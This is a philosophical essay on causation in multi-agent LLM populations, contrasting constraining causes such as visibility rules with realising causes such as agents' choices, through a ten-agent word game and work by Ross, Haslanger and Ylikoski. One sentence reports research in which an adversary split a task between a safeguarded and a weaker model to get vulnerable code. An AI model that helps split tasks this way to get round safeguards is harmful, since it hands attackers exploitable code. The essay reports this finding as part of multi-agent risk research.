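# Constraining and realising causes in explanations of multi-agent outcomes

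## What are the agents, the setting and the outcome?

When many AI agents interact, the group can produce an outcome that no member chose, such as a common word for a thing, a high market price, or endorsements concentrated on one news item. An explanation may cite what the agents did as well as the conditions they acted under, meaning the rules of the exchange, the information each agent had, or the agents' earlier training. Social scientists have long disagreed about whether to put individual decisions or social structure first when explaining human groups, and philosophers of causation have developed many of the tools for sorting out the dispute. These tools are convenient to apply to groups of AI agents because an experimenter can rerun a group while changing only one condition.

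### Populations and their outcomes

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a given text continues. On its own, it returns a reply and stops. It becomes part of an agent when it can act, observe the result and adjust, which is roughly how *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent. The paper describes an "agentic LLM" as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and stores information needed in later steps.

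In a population of such agents, the output of one enters the prompts of others. Software is easy to copy, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, so ten agents may well be ten copies of one model that differ only in their prompts. Verbs such as "see", "say" and "remember" are shorthand for this exchange of text. An agent "sees" a past choice when the harness has written that choice into its prompt.

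An aggregate outcome is a property of the whole population or of a whole run, such as the share of agents using one word or the average price. Agent-level features belong to an individual agent and include its weights (the numbers that training adjusted), memory, instructions and actions. Setting-level features belong to the conditions in which the agents act, such as the payoffs, the order of turns, or who sees what. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that includes all three. Agents browsed a feed of 48 news items, reshuffled at random on every visit, and endorsed almost exclusively the items in the first few slots. A visible count of earlier endorsements mattered only among those top items. The concentration of endorsements is the aggregate outcome, each endorsement is an agent-level feature, and the order of the items and the visibility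 of the counts are setting-level features.

The boundary between agent and setting is partly a matter of convention. In the formula given in van Duijn's textbook, the harness is half of the agent. But the harness also inserts other agents' choices into the prompt, so it implements the rule about who sees what. The sensible approach is to count that rule as part of the setting, and the resulting contents of an agent's prompt or memory as part of that agent.

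### Emergence and accumulation

Writers often call the outcomes of these populations "emergent", a word with several meanings. Hammond and colleagues use it for behaviour that a complex entity with interacting parts exhibits but that none of the parts exhibits when viewed individually. They distinguish this from mere accumulation. If ten agents each have a four-in-five tendency to say A and never interact, about eight will say A, and their individual tendencies are enough to explain that result.

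Their own, less clear-cut example of accumulation involves a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Each model alone produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts, while an adversary who split the task between them succeeded in 43%. One could dispute this classification because neither model alone comes near the joint result. Presumably it counts as accumulation because each model did its own sub-task and someone else combined the results.

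*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a clearer case of emergence, in which 24 copies of a model played a naming game. At each step the program drew two agents at random, and each output a name from a pool of ten letters. Both agents' scores rose if the names matched and fell if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions, but no mention of a wider population and no reward for agreement across it. With three of the four models tested (all now old), every agent was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round.

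The experimenters then cut the pool to two names. In the case they analyse most closely, agents with an empty memory showed no detectable preference (p = 0.11 against an even split). By an agent's third interaction, its choices favoured one of the names, and the populations tended to settle on that name, a group bias that was not detectable in agents tested alone.

That result is emergent under the definition, though this depends on what "viewed individually" covers. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses tables that other researchers made by prompting single models with a description of each possible memory and recording how likely the model was to reply with each of two words. Anyone with such a table can simulate the group without running a live model. A model that favours neither word when its memory is empty may favour one when given a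 history, and testing the model alone with that history would reveal the preference. In this report, "emergent" therefore means only that the agents do not show the behaviour in the ordinary test of one agent alone, not that the outcome is inexplicable or independent of the agents.

### Ten agents and two words

A smaller game will serve as the running example. Ten agents take part in repeated rounds, and in every round each of them says word A or word B. Four kinds of variable describe the game, a variable being anything that can take one of several values:

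- T is the leaning that training gave the agents, here the chance that an agent says A when it has nothing else to go on.
- S is the rule for who sees whose past choices.
- X1 to X10 are the ten choices, each of them A or B, with a fresh set in every round.
- M is the share of agents saying A, from 0 to 1.

To calculate numerical results, we can assume that all ten agents are copies that follow the same rule, which is cruder than any real model's behaviour. Each agent says the word that was more common among the previous round's choices it can see. If it can see none, or the two words are tied, it says A with probability T.

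| | T = 0.5 | T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| S: nobody sees any past choice | M averages 0.50; all ten agree in about 1 round in 512 | M averages 0.60; all ten agree in about 1 round in 160 |
| S: everybody sees all ten choices of the last round | every run ends in agreement, on A in 50% of runs | every run ends in agreement, on A in 79% of runs |

The bottom row follows from the first-round probabilities. When everything is visible, the first majority determines every later round. At T = 0.6, the first round gives A a majority with probability 0.63 and B with probability 0.17; otherwise the words tie and the agents draw again. A therefore wins 0.63/0.80, or 79%, of the rounds that produce the first majority.

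S can take other values. For example, the agents could be in a ring, with each seeing its own last choice and those of its two neighbours. If five agents in a row say A and the other five say B, every agent is in its local majority, so none switches and M stays at 0.5. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports a similar pattern among real models choosing between colours. When agents running on Mistral Large failed to agree, most had the same colour as their neighbours, while a few kept switching back and forth.

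Real agents follow majorities less strictly than the crude rule implies. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) measured the tendency to follow the majority in ten models that were popular at the time, in groups of fifty agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) restates the curve for the probability of adopting an opinion as P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is the group's lean (2M − 1 in the notation above) and β is the "majority force". As β grows, the curve approaches the crude rule with T = 0.5. At β = 1, an agent that sees eight of ten choosing A says A with a probability of about 0.77, and below β = 1 the group does not coordinate.

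For most of the models, β also fell as the group grew. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying a slight majority in a long list. Whatever the cause, β depends partly on the setting, although one would naturally treat it as a trait of the agent.

The example also simplifies T by varying only the agents' initial leaning. Their habit of following a majority came from training too, but the example holds it constant.

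### Causes, interventions and graphs

This report uses an interventionist account of causation to ask whether T, S or the choices cause M. The best-known philosophical statement of this account is James Woodward's. In *What is social structural explanation?*, Ross (2023) defines X as a cause of Y if, in some background conditions, an intervention that changes the value of X will produce a change in the value of Y. Such an X is called a difference-maker for Y.

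An intervention is a change made to one variable from outside, so that any later change in another variable can be traced to it. A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows why this notion is needed. A barometer's reading and a coming storm go together because air pressure drives both. A falling needle is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't cause one.

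The encyclopedia gives four conditions that a proper intervention must meet, which translate easily to the word game. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether agent 3's first choice affects the later course of a run.

1. The experimenter alone must settle what agent 3 says, so that T no longer has any influence on it.
2. The manipulation must not reach the outcome by another road, as it would if the same edit also slipped the word A into everybody's prompt.
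3. The decision to intervene must not itself depend on something that affects the outcome. Forcing an A only with models known to lean towards A would break this condition.
4. Other causes of the outcome, those that do not lie on the path from agent 3's choice to the result, must keep the values they had.

With T at 0.5 and everybody's choices visible, forcing agent 3 to say A in the first round only raises the chance that the run ends in A from 50% to about 62%. That one choice is therefore a difference-maker for the final share. With nobody's choices visible, the same intervention has no effect on any later round. The phrase "in some background conditions" therefore matters, and failing to find an effect in one setting does not show that the variable has none elsewhere.

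Flint Ashery and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They let a population settle on one name, then added agents that output a rival name at every turn, regardless of their history. When there were enough of these committed agents, the whole population switched to the rival name.

A causal graph records such relations with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the word game, arrows run from T and S to the choices, and from the choices in one round to those in the next. S determines which of the arrows between rounds exist. If no choices are visible, there are none. Each variable also has an equation. Agent 3's choice, for example, is a function of T, the past choices agent 3 can see under S, and a chance term for everything the graph leaves out. To represent an intervention on that choice, one deletes every arrow pointing into it, replaces its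 equation with "X3 = A", and leaves all the other equations unchanged.

The size of an effect is then the difference between what Y would be, on average, with X set to one value and with X set to another, against the same background. Raising T from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.10 to the average final share when nobody sees anything and 0.29 when everybody sees everything. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a real parallel, in which the collective bias towards the word "African" in one pair of words rose from 0.626 in the smallest population shown to 1.00 in the largest, where every run settled on that word.

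How much S matters also depends on which outcome is being explained. At T = 0.5, switching S from "nobody sees" to "everybody sees" leaves the average share at exactly one half, but it makes nearly all the difference to whether the ten agents agree.

One objection to this account of causation is that an intervention is itself a causal notion, so the definition cannot explain causation to somebody who has no concept of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes this but replies that the circularity is harmless, because testing whether X causes Y requires knowing how X was changed, not whether X causes Y. If it required knowing the answer in advance, experiments would be impossible.

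The other objection is that the account counts too many things as causes. It counts a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of the plant's death, but the failure would not be a cause under a theory that requires some transfer of energy from cause to effect. The broader definition is an advantage here, because a rule that keeps agents from seeing one another changes what they do without transferring anything to anyone.

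### The two questions

M is the number of agents saying A in a round, divided by ten, so the choices in that round make up M rather than cause it. Forcing agent 3 to switch from B to A raises M by 0.1 at once, by arithmetic. Ross notes that causal reasoning commonly requires that one can change the cause without changing the effect at the same time, but no experimenter could change M while leaving all ten choices as they were. Agent 3's choice can still have a causal effect on M in later rounds.

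That oddity raises the first question of this report. T and S are in place before the agents say anything, and they influence M by influencing the choices. The run proceeds through the choices, which together also make up M. How, then, do T and S differ from the choices as explanations of M?

The second question is whether the agents and the setting, or either of them, deserve credit for the outcome because together they fix it. Two runs with the same leaning, rule and choices cannot differ in M. Philosophers call this general kind of dependence supervenience. But in any given round the ten choices fix M by themselves. Adding S to the list leaves M fixed, but so would adding an irrelevant factor such as the colour of the server's casing.

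This report uses "constraining variable" for a causal variable that limits or channels which outcomes the process can reach, without itself setting the process going. Realising variables describe what the agents do in the run, and their values carry out the process and together make up the outcome. S is the natural candidate for a constraining variable and the ten choices are the natural candidates for realising variables, but T is harder to place.

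"Constraining cause" and "realising cause" are not standard terms. The closest existing ideas are Ross's "causal constraint" and Fred Dretske's older distinction between structuring and triggering causes, which Ross takes up. Neither matches exactly, because a triggering cause starts a process, while the agents' choices also make up the outcome.

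## What does it mean for a rule or a setting to constrain an outcome?

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes is easiest to see in an electrical circuit where a wire runs from a switch to either a light or a bell. The switch is the triggering cause, because flipping it makes the device respond at that moment. The wire is the structuring cause, because its position determines whether the response is a light or a ring. Ross retells the example in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences* and points out that the switch gives a person control only over when the device responds, and the wire only over how it responds.

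The distinction also applies to human behaviour. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, takes up Dretske's example of Clyde, who stands when the queen enters the room. The queen's entrance explains why he stood just then. Etiquette, which requires a subject to stand for a queen, explains why he stood rather than clapped or took off his hat. In general, if C causes E, C is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is whatever made C cause E rather than some other effect.

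The term "structuring cause" is slightly ambiguous. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines structuring causes as events, which would include the electrician's act of connecting the wire but not the wire itself. Ross applies the term to the wire. In the word game, the same ambiguity is between a programmer's writing the visibility rule and the rule's being in force during the run. This matters little to an interventionist, because the variable S records which rule is in force, and writing a new rule is a way of changing the value of S.

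### The treat in the ball

Haslanger asks how a social structure, such as a labour market or a family, can explain what an individual does. Her simplest analogy is a dog treat inside a ball. She throws the ball, and it rolls down a hill into a gully. To explain where the treat ended up, Haslanger thinks it is better to explain where the ball went and add that the treat was inside than to follow the treat through every bounce. The explanation by way of the ball would still hold if she had thrown it higher or the wind had been stronger, and it shows that catching the ball would have kept the treat out of the gully. If she had thrown a loose handful of treats, saying that one of them was part of the handful would have explained almost nothing about where it landed.

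The word game has the same kind of stability. When every agent sees everything, every run ends in agreement, no matter which agents open with A. A record of who said what in the first round therefore doesn't help explain why they agree at all.

Haslanger borrows a second example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of fifty exactly one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. Her excellent exam isn't enough to explain her grade, because several students may have written excellent exams and she had to write the best one. With three grades available and no quota, there are 3⁵⁰ ways to grade the class, or about 7 × 10²³. The quota leaves about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them, roughly one in 230 million. It also makes the students' grades depend on one another, so if Mary gets the A, Bob can't.

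In another of Haslanger's examples, as Ross retells it, Jason takes the first bus of the morning to a factory job that starts at six. The city cuts the route. Jason can't afford any other way to get there, the manager has no other shift to offer, and Jason loses the job. His preferences don't explain the loss, because he wanted to go to work. If the bus had still been running and he had stayed in bed, his choice would have explained it.

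Haslanger treats structural explanation as explaining a part by the whole it belongs to. Ross keeps the idea of constraint but drops the part-whole relation, for two reasons. First, if a treat is inside a ball, nobody can move the ball without moving the treat at the same moment, so the ball's position can't cause the treat's position in the interventionist sense. Second, everything is part of many wholes. Jason belongs to a family, a church and the population of the Earth, and none of these explains why he lost his job.

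The complaint about membership is a little unfair, because the loose handful shows that Haslanger never thought membership was enough. Her account also requires the parts to constrain one another. But once she adds that requirement, the constraint explains the outcome, which is Ross's point. In the word game, for example, the ten agents belong to the same population whether they see everything or nothing, so their membership can't explain why they agree in only one of these cases, but S can.

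### Ross's causal constraints

Ross replaces the part-whole relation with two interacting causes, social structure and individual choice. Causes interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In her example of a flashlight with one battery, the switch controls the bulb only when the battery is in, and inserting the battery lights the bulb only when the switch is on. Similarly, social structure supplies a set of options and the individual chooses among them. A person offered two health insurance plans affects their own health by choosing between them, but if no plan is offered, social structure alone determines the outcome.

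S and the first-round choices interact in this sense. Agent 3's forced opening affected later rounds only when other agents could see it, and the effect of S also depends on the first-round choices. Suppose ten agents stand in a ring, and in the first round six in a row say A and the other four say B. If each agent sees only itself and its two neighbours, nobody ever switches and M stays at 0.6. If every agent sees all ten, M goes to 1 in the next round. But if all ten open with A, M stays at 1 under both rules.

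Interaction is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which of two causes is the constraint. Ross therefore gives four further features of a causal constraint:

1. It limits the values that the outcome can take.
2. People often conceive of it as separate from, or external to, the process it limits.
3. It is relatively fixed compared with the other causes.
4. It structures or guides the outcome without triggering it.

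S limits M, and how much depends on the value of S. If every agent strictly follows the majority it sees, the possibilities are as follows.

| S: who sees whose last choice | Values at which M can settle |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees any choice | None; M keeps moving among all eleven values from 0 to 1 |
| Each agent sees itself and its two neighbours in a ring | 0, 1, and every tenth from 0.2 to 0.8 |
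| Everybody sees all ten choices | 0 or 1 |

The ring excludes 0.1 and 0.9 because a lone dissenter sees that both neighbours said the other word and switches in the next round.

S is also external to the choices, since the harness applies the rule and nothing an agent says alters it. Ross regards constraints as fixed because they change more slowly than the things they constrain and are harder to change. S is fixed in the first sense, since it stays the same for a whole run while the choices change every round. But it isn't hard to change, because a programmer can rewrite the rule in a minute, whereas altering the agents' leaning T may require retraining a model. For software agents, comparing timescales is the more useful test.

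Finally, S triggers nothing. Setting S to "everybody sees" produces no words until the program prompts the agents. It also doesn't select the winning word, which depends on the first majority. But not everything in the setting is a constraint, because the call that prompts an agent to take its turn also comes from the setting, and that call is a trigger.

### Copper wire

Some features of the setting are necessary for the run but do not constrain the outcome in question. Dretske's circuit needs a wire that conducts electricity, so copper will work and dental floss, in Ross's example, will not. But the light and the bell both need a conducting wire, so replacing the copper with floss would stop the device from responding at all. The wire's material therefore helps explain why the device responded, but not why the light came on rather than the bell, which depends on the wire's position.

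In the word game, the server's power supply is like the copper, because the agents need it whether they agree or disagree.

S can be a constraint for one question and background for another. At T = 0.5, S affects whether the agents agree but, on its own, favours neither word. To explain why they agreed on A rather than B, one has to cite the first-round choices and the rule that let them spread. Haslanger similarly distinguishes asking why Mary rather than Bob got the A from asking why Mary got an A rather than a B. A claim that a rule constrained an outcome is therefore incomplete unless the alternative outcome is clear.

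### Boundaries and timescales

Calling a constraint "external" raises the question of what it is external to. In *Mechanistic Causation and Constraints*, Winning cites several philosophers of biology who hold that the boundaries of a mechanism depend partly on what the investigator wants to explain. The harness presents the same problem. If it counts as half of each agent, as in van Duijn and colleagues' formula, then S is inside the agents. It would be odd if S stopped being a constraint just because the boundary was drawn differently.

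The best reply is to require only that structure and individuals be distinct causal variables, which is part of how Ross explains "external" in a footnote. An experimenter can change who sees what while leaving the agents' weights, instructions and first-round choices alone. The effect on M will be the same wherever anyone draws the boundary of the agent. This fits Winning's own view that constraints belong to the causal structure of the world and only the division into parts depends on the investigator's interests.

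An agent-level feature can therefore be a constraint. If agent 3 has a standing instruction to say A in every round, M can never fall below 0.1. The instruction meets the relaxed test because it holds for the whole run, starts nothing, and is a different variable from the choices of the other nine agents. This seems right, since whether a variable is constraining depends on its role in the process, not on whether it belongs to an agent or to the setting.

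Whether something counts as fixed also depends on the timescale. In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) say that something constrains a process at a given timescale if its relevant properties stay the same throughout the process and affect how the process goes. Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen over short periods, but over longer ones they degrade and the body has to repair them.

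This also helps with settings that vary within a run. In the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues, no pairing lasted longer than one exchange, but pairs were always drawn at random, and the constraint on the run was this rule.

### Enabling and tilting

Letting all the agents see everything gives them information and makes lasting agreement possible in practice. Without it, at T = 0.5, the chance that all ten agree in both of two given consecutive rounds is about one in 262,000. The word "constraint" suggests that something is missing, like Jason's bus, but this setting takes nothing away from the agents.

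Haslanger accepts that social structures enable as well as constrain. Nobody can make idli, a steamed rice cake, without a steamer and some idea of what idli is, but having both adds it to the dishes a person can make. Often the same change can be described as either enabling or limiting. For example, the visibility that makes agreement certain also rules out every lasting value of M between 0 and 1. Which description sounds more natural depends on the outcome one has in mind and the rule used for comparison.

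A setting that excludes no outcome is harder to count as a constraint. On the tanh curve for real models, an agent's chance of following the majority never reaches 1, so every sequence of choices remains possible whatever the value of S. The setting can still change the probability of a sequence about a thousandfold. Suppose the majority force is fairly strong (β = 3) and all ten agents have just said A. If they can all see this, the chance that all ten say A again is about 98%. If they can see nothing, it is about 0.1%.

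Ross allows for such cases by distinguishing extreme constraints from strong ones. An extreme constraint leaves only one outcome, while a strong constraint makes some outcomes much easier or more rational than others. Her example of a strong constraint is the distance to the nearest shop selling fresh food, which might be one, three or five miles. Haslanger's case of Lisa and Larry would also qualify. They are equally qualified and have a new baby, but they can't afford childcare. Women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn. Nothing forbids Lisa to keep her job, but it is reasonable for the couple to decide that she should be the one to cut back. Other women in her position will tend to reach the same decision, even if their histories and personalities are very different.

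But admitting strong constraints weakens the first of Ross's features. Probabilities add up to one, so anything that makes some outcomes more likely makes others less likely. Every cause that shifts the odds therefore limits the outcome in this sense, including agent 3's opening word. The other features then have to distinguish constraints from other causes. S applies throughout the run and affects every choice after the first round, whereas agent 3's opening word is a single event within the run. This is a real difference in role rather than strength, so a rule can be a constraint and have only a slight effect, and a single choice may sometimes matter more than the rule.

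### Constraints that are not causes

Some philosophers use "constraint" for something other than a cause. In *Explanations by Constraint*, Lange (2023) uses it for a principle that any possible cause would have to respect. If conservation of energy is such a constraint, an isolated system's total energy would stay the same even if nature contained an additional force. Listing the actual forces and showing that each conserves energy would therefore miss the reason the total stays the same.

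Lange finds a similar case in linguistics. Languages classify relatives differently. For example, some have four words for grandparents where English has two. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier compared several hundred real systems with a huge number of merely possible ones, and found that nearly all the real ones come close to the best available trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. This has a causal explanation, since a language that is easy to learn and informative is useful to its speakers. But Lange argues that those causes don't explain why no possible system could be both simpler and more informative than the best ones.

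The word game also has limits of this kind. With ten agents, M can't be 0.55, regardless of how a developer trained them or what they see, and no intervention on S will change that.

In an earlier book, Lange argued that explanations by constraint are never causal, partly because they offer no obvious variable to change. Ross replies with examples of constraints that do vary. When a large clot from a leg vein breaks loose, it lodges in the lung because the leg veins lead there. If those veins led to another organ, the clot would damage that organ instead. The paths of sensory nerves actually differ from person to person, which helps explain why damage to the same spinal nerve has different effects in different patients.

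The disagreement is partly about the word "constraint", which Lange notes has several senses in physics. S is a constraint in Ross's sense but not in Lange's, because it is a rule that a programmer could have written differently.

In a real run of the word game, changing S changes what the agents read and therefore what they say, so S limits M causally. One might still suspect that the limit is mathematical instead, because the values in the table came from reasoning alone, as did Euler's proof that nobody could cross each of the bridges of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk. But the reasoning about the game assumes that every agent follows the majority it sees. Only an experiment can show whether a particular model does that, or whether the harness puts the right choices into the prompts.

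### Rules that the agents write or enforce

Ross holds that social structure constrains individuals but is not constrained by them. She limits this claim to people who can't change the structure, or to periods too short for them to do so, and she grants that humans are a cause of social structure in the long run. Agents that can change their own rules between rounds may become a cause of their social structure much sooner.

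Suppose the program checks the word game every ten rounds. If at least eight of the ten agents said the same word in the last round, everybody sees everything for the next ten rounds. Otherwise, nobody sees anything. At T = 0.5, a population that starts with no visibility has about an 11% chance of passing each check, so it needs about nine checks on average. After that it never goes back, because visibility produces enough agreement to pass every later check.

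Mossio and colleagues call a system self-maintaining when a constrained process helps preserve the conditions that its constraint depends on. One of their examples is the pattern of rotating cells that forms in a liquid heated from below. The cells draw in the surrounding liquid, which helps maintain the pattern. By contrast, a ball rolling down an inclined plane does nothing to maintain the plane.

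Such feedback doesn't make the causal account circular, as long as each variable is assigned a time. S in rounds 11 to 20 is an effect of the choices in round 10 and a cause of later choices. Over those ten rounds, S has all four of Ross's features. Over two hundred rounds, S is part of what needs explaining, and the constraint is the program's rule for revising it. If the agents could also revise that rule, the only long-run constraints would be whatever they still couldn't change.

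A rule that the agents enforce themselves presents a different difficulty. Code that hides choices works whether or not the agents cooperate. But suppose the agents enforce a rule against saying B by deducting points from any agent that says it. The rule is in force only while enough of them keep deducting points, so nobody can remove it without changing what some of the agents do. It still constrains each agent individually, because the other nine will penalise that agent for saying B. Haslanger makes a similar point about human societies, where one person can't alter the shared meanings and materials just by thinking or acting differently. For the ten agents together, however, the penalties are part of their own conduct. The penalties can still be a cause of M, but they are not a condition imposed on all ten from outside the group.

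## Do the agents' actions cause the collective outcome or make it up?

A mechanism can be responsible for something in at least two ways. It may produce the thing at the end of a causal process, or it may underlie the thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains. The word game involves both, since the choices in earlier rounds help cause the final M and those in the last round make it up.

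The term "realising variable" therefore covers two relations, causing and constituting. Which relation a choice has to M depends on which round's M is being explained. The choices in round 19 constitute M in round 19 and are causes of M in round 20.

### Setting the variables separately

In *Antireductionist Interventionism*, Stern and Eva (2020) agree with Ross that one must be able to manipulate a cause and its effect separately. To test this for two variables, one can list every combination of their values and ask whether an experimenter could bring each about. Ten choices can form 1,024 patterns and M has eleven values, which makes 11,264 combinations. Only 1,024 of these are possible, because each pattern allows just one value of M, so the choices and M fail the test. S and the first-round choices pass, because any pattern of first-round choices can occur under any visibility rule.

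A single choice in the last round comes close to passing the test. Agent 3 can say A while M is anything from 0.1 to 1, or B while M is anything from 0 to 0.9, so only two of the 22 combinations are impossible. This may be why people are tempted to call the choice a cause of M in that round. But if the other nine agents' choices are fixed, neither agent 3's choice nor M can change without the other changing too.

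M's definition lists what makes it up, but the parts of other outcomes are less clear. When a group of agents finds a bug in a program, for example, the agent that formats the report may or may not be part of the finding. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to a whole's behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can manipulate a whole and its part independently, as a proper intervention requires. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* counters that scientists do experiments of this kind all the time. They do, but this doesn't show that the experiments are interventions in the strict sense.

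*Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) now holds that a mechanism's relevant parts are those that lie causally between its input and its output. By that standard, the formatting agent is relevant if the report has to pass through it. Baumgartner and Casini criticise the new account too, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, so there is no agreed test for the harder cases.

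### Many patterns, one share

A pattern of choices realises a value of M if it is one way for M to have that value. There are 210 ways for exactly six of ten agents to say A, so M = 0.6 has 210 possible realisers, while M = 1 has only one. Philosophers call a property with more than one possible realiser multiply realisable.

This is why one can't identify a value of M with the pattern of choices that realises it. Ylikoski gives the general argument in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*. If M = 0.6 were the same thing as agents 1 to 6 saying A, and also as agents 5 to 10 saying A, then those two patterns would be the same as each other, and they aren't. Constitution also takes no time and runs in only one direction, since the choices make up M and not the reverse. Supervenience is a weaker relation because it is only a pattern of covariation. Ylikoski compares the difference between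 supervenience and constitution to the difference between correlation and causation.

Ylikoski also argues that constitutive explanations explain capacities, not events. His example is a glass. How it became fragile and why it broke are causal questions about its history. What makes it fragile is a constitutive question, and the answer describes its molecules and their bonds as they are now. One can ask the same three questions about ten agents that agree on A:

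- How did the group become able to agree? Training gave the agents a habit of following majorities, and a programmer let them see one another's choices.
- What makes the group able to agree? Its members follow majorities and can see one another.
- Why did it agree on A in this run? The first majority was for A.

None of these answers includes the choices in the last round. Saying that the share of A was high because most agents said A only restates the outcome.

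The middle answer does mention S. For Ylikoski, a system's parts and their organisation together constitute its capacities, and who sees whom is part of the group's organisation. Switching S to "everybody sees" therefore immediately gives the group the capacity to agree, but causes actual agreement only later. If the system is only the ten agents, S is part of the circumstances in which they display the capacity. Wherever one draws the boundary, Ylikoski warns against always studying a capacity by looking inside the system. An electric drill left in a nuclear reactor can cause a disaster, but nobody would study that ability by taking the drill apart.

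### Coleman's boat

The sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram, now known as Coleman's boat, that separates the steps between a social condition and a social outcome. One arrow runs down from the condition to the agents' beliefs, values or opportunities, a second runs along the bottom to their behaviour, and a third runs up to the outcome. Coleman's favourite example was Max Weber's thesis about capitalism, in which Protestant doctrine gives people certain values, these values change how they approach economic life, and their economic behaviour helps bring about capitalist organisation. Coleman complained that Weber said almost nothing about the last step.

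Coleman read all three arrows as causal. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, argues that the downward arrow can't always be straightforwardly causal, and uses Weber's case to show this. A society's being Protestant consists partly of what its members believe and value, so when the whole society converts, some of the change in values is part of the conversion rather than an effect of it.

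In the word game, the downward arrow from S to the text in each agent's prompt is causal, because the harness applies the rule and then writes the prompt. The arrow from prompt to choice is also causal. The upward arrow is partly causal and partly constitutive, because choices in one round cause choices in the next, and the choices in the last round constitute M. M is calculated by adding up the last round's choices, but the process that produces those choices isn't additive, because the agents respond to one another.

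Some versions of the diagram have a fourth arrow, straight across the top from condition to outcome. Ylikoski labels it with a question mark because the rest of the diagram is used to find out whether that connection is causal and why it holds. "S affects M" is a true causal claim about such a connection, although S affects M only through the agents' choices.

Pierucci and colleagues apply the same three-step scheme to AI agents. They treat rules, networks, incentives and visibility as causes, and aggregate outcomes as what needs explaining. They also place the rules of interaction inside the mechanism, because changing them can change how individual responses add up to a collective result. This is compatible with treating S as a cause, since S can belong to the mechanism that produces M without being one of the things M consists of.

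### Target, base and causes

Epstein (2011), in *Agent-Based Modeling and the Fallacies of Individualism*, offers terms that avoid the ambiguity of the upward arrow. The target is what a model is meant to explain. The base ontology contains whatever the target consists in, and the causal ontology contains whatever acts on that base. For example, when a pot of water heats on a stove, the water's temperature consists in the state of its molecules. The pot acts on those molecules but is not part of what the temperature consists in.

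The philosopher Epstein notes that this difference is hard to see in equations. The formulas for M and for agent 3's next choice both have an equals sign and a list of inputs, but the first defines M, while the second describes how an agent responds.

Changing the target can also move a variable from one category to another, as the word game shows.

| | Target: M in the last round | Target: the group's chance of ending on A, before the run starts |
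|---|---|---|
| T, the leaning from training | Cause | Base |
| S, who sees whose choices | Cause | Base |
| Choices before the last round | Cause | Neither |
| Choices in the last round | Base | Neither |

When everything is visible, raising T increases the group's chance of ending on A as soon as the agents have the new leaning, but M changes only after they have spoken. In the right-hand column, the group includes the harness.

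The base of an average may also include more than the members' own features. Epstein imagines four first-year students aged 17 to 20 who spend a day in a lecture hall. Outside, parents win the lottery or go bankrupt and withdraw their children from the college, and the average age of the class moves from 18½ to 19½ and then to 19 while nobody in the hall changes. Epstein uses such cases to argue against the view that social facts depend only on individuals. M can change in the same way. If six of ten agents say A and the harness removes one of the other four from the list before counting, M rises from 0.6 to 0.67 though no agent has changed its answer. The membership rule is a feature of the setting, but here it helps constitute M. So we can't assume that features of the setting are always causes and features of the agents are always constituents.

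### The exclusion argument

People often say that one aggregate outcome caused another, for example that an item gained endorsements because it was already popular. In the word game, the equivalent claim is that M in round 2 is 1 because M in round 1 was 0.6. Craver and Bechtel would analyse the claim that the majority drew agent 3 towards A as a hybrid of causation and constitution. The choices that made up the majority caused agent 3's next choice, so all the causation is between choices.

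Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument leads to a stronger conclusion, that the higher-level variable causes nothing. Kim aimed it at the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them, but Stern and Eva note that others have extended it to any multiply realisable property.

1. M in round 1 is not identical to the actual pattern of choices, because 209 other patterns would have given the same M.
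2. The choices in round 1 are enough to cause the choices in round 2.
3. The choices in round 2 fix M in round 2.
4. The choices in round 1 are therefore enough to bring about M in round 2, and nothing is left for M in round 1 to do.

One could reply that M in round 2 has two sufficient causes, like the death of someone hit by two bullets at once. Kim thought it too implausible that every effect of a higher-level property has two sufficient causes.

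Michael Baumgartner reaches a similar conclusion from the interventionist account itself. An intervention on M in round 1 must not change any other cause of M in round 2 that isn't on the path from M in round 1. But nobody can change M without changing at least one agent's choice, and the choices affect the next round independently of M. So no change to M is a proper intervention, and on this account M can't be a cause if no intervention on it is possible.

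*The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard 2023) extends the argument to every object with parts. Firing a gun at close range causes the victim's death, but nobody can make the gun fire without changing the states of its particles, which also affect the victim's body. By Baumgartner's reasoning, the firing therefore causes nothing. Such a sweeping conclusion suggests a mistake in what counts as an intervention, but we still need to identify that mistake.

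### Replies

Interventionists usually reply that one shouldn't try to hold the choices fixed while changing M. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to control for when one variable supervenes on another. In 2015 he revised his account so that an intervention on a variable may also change its supervenience base.

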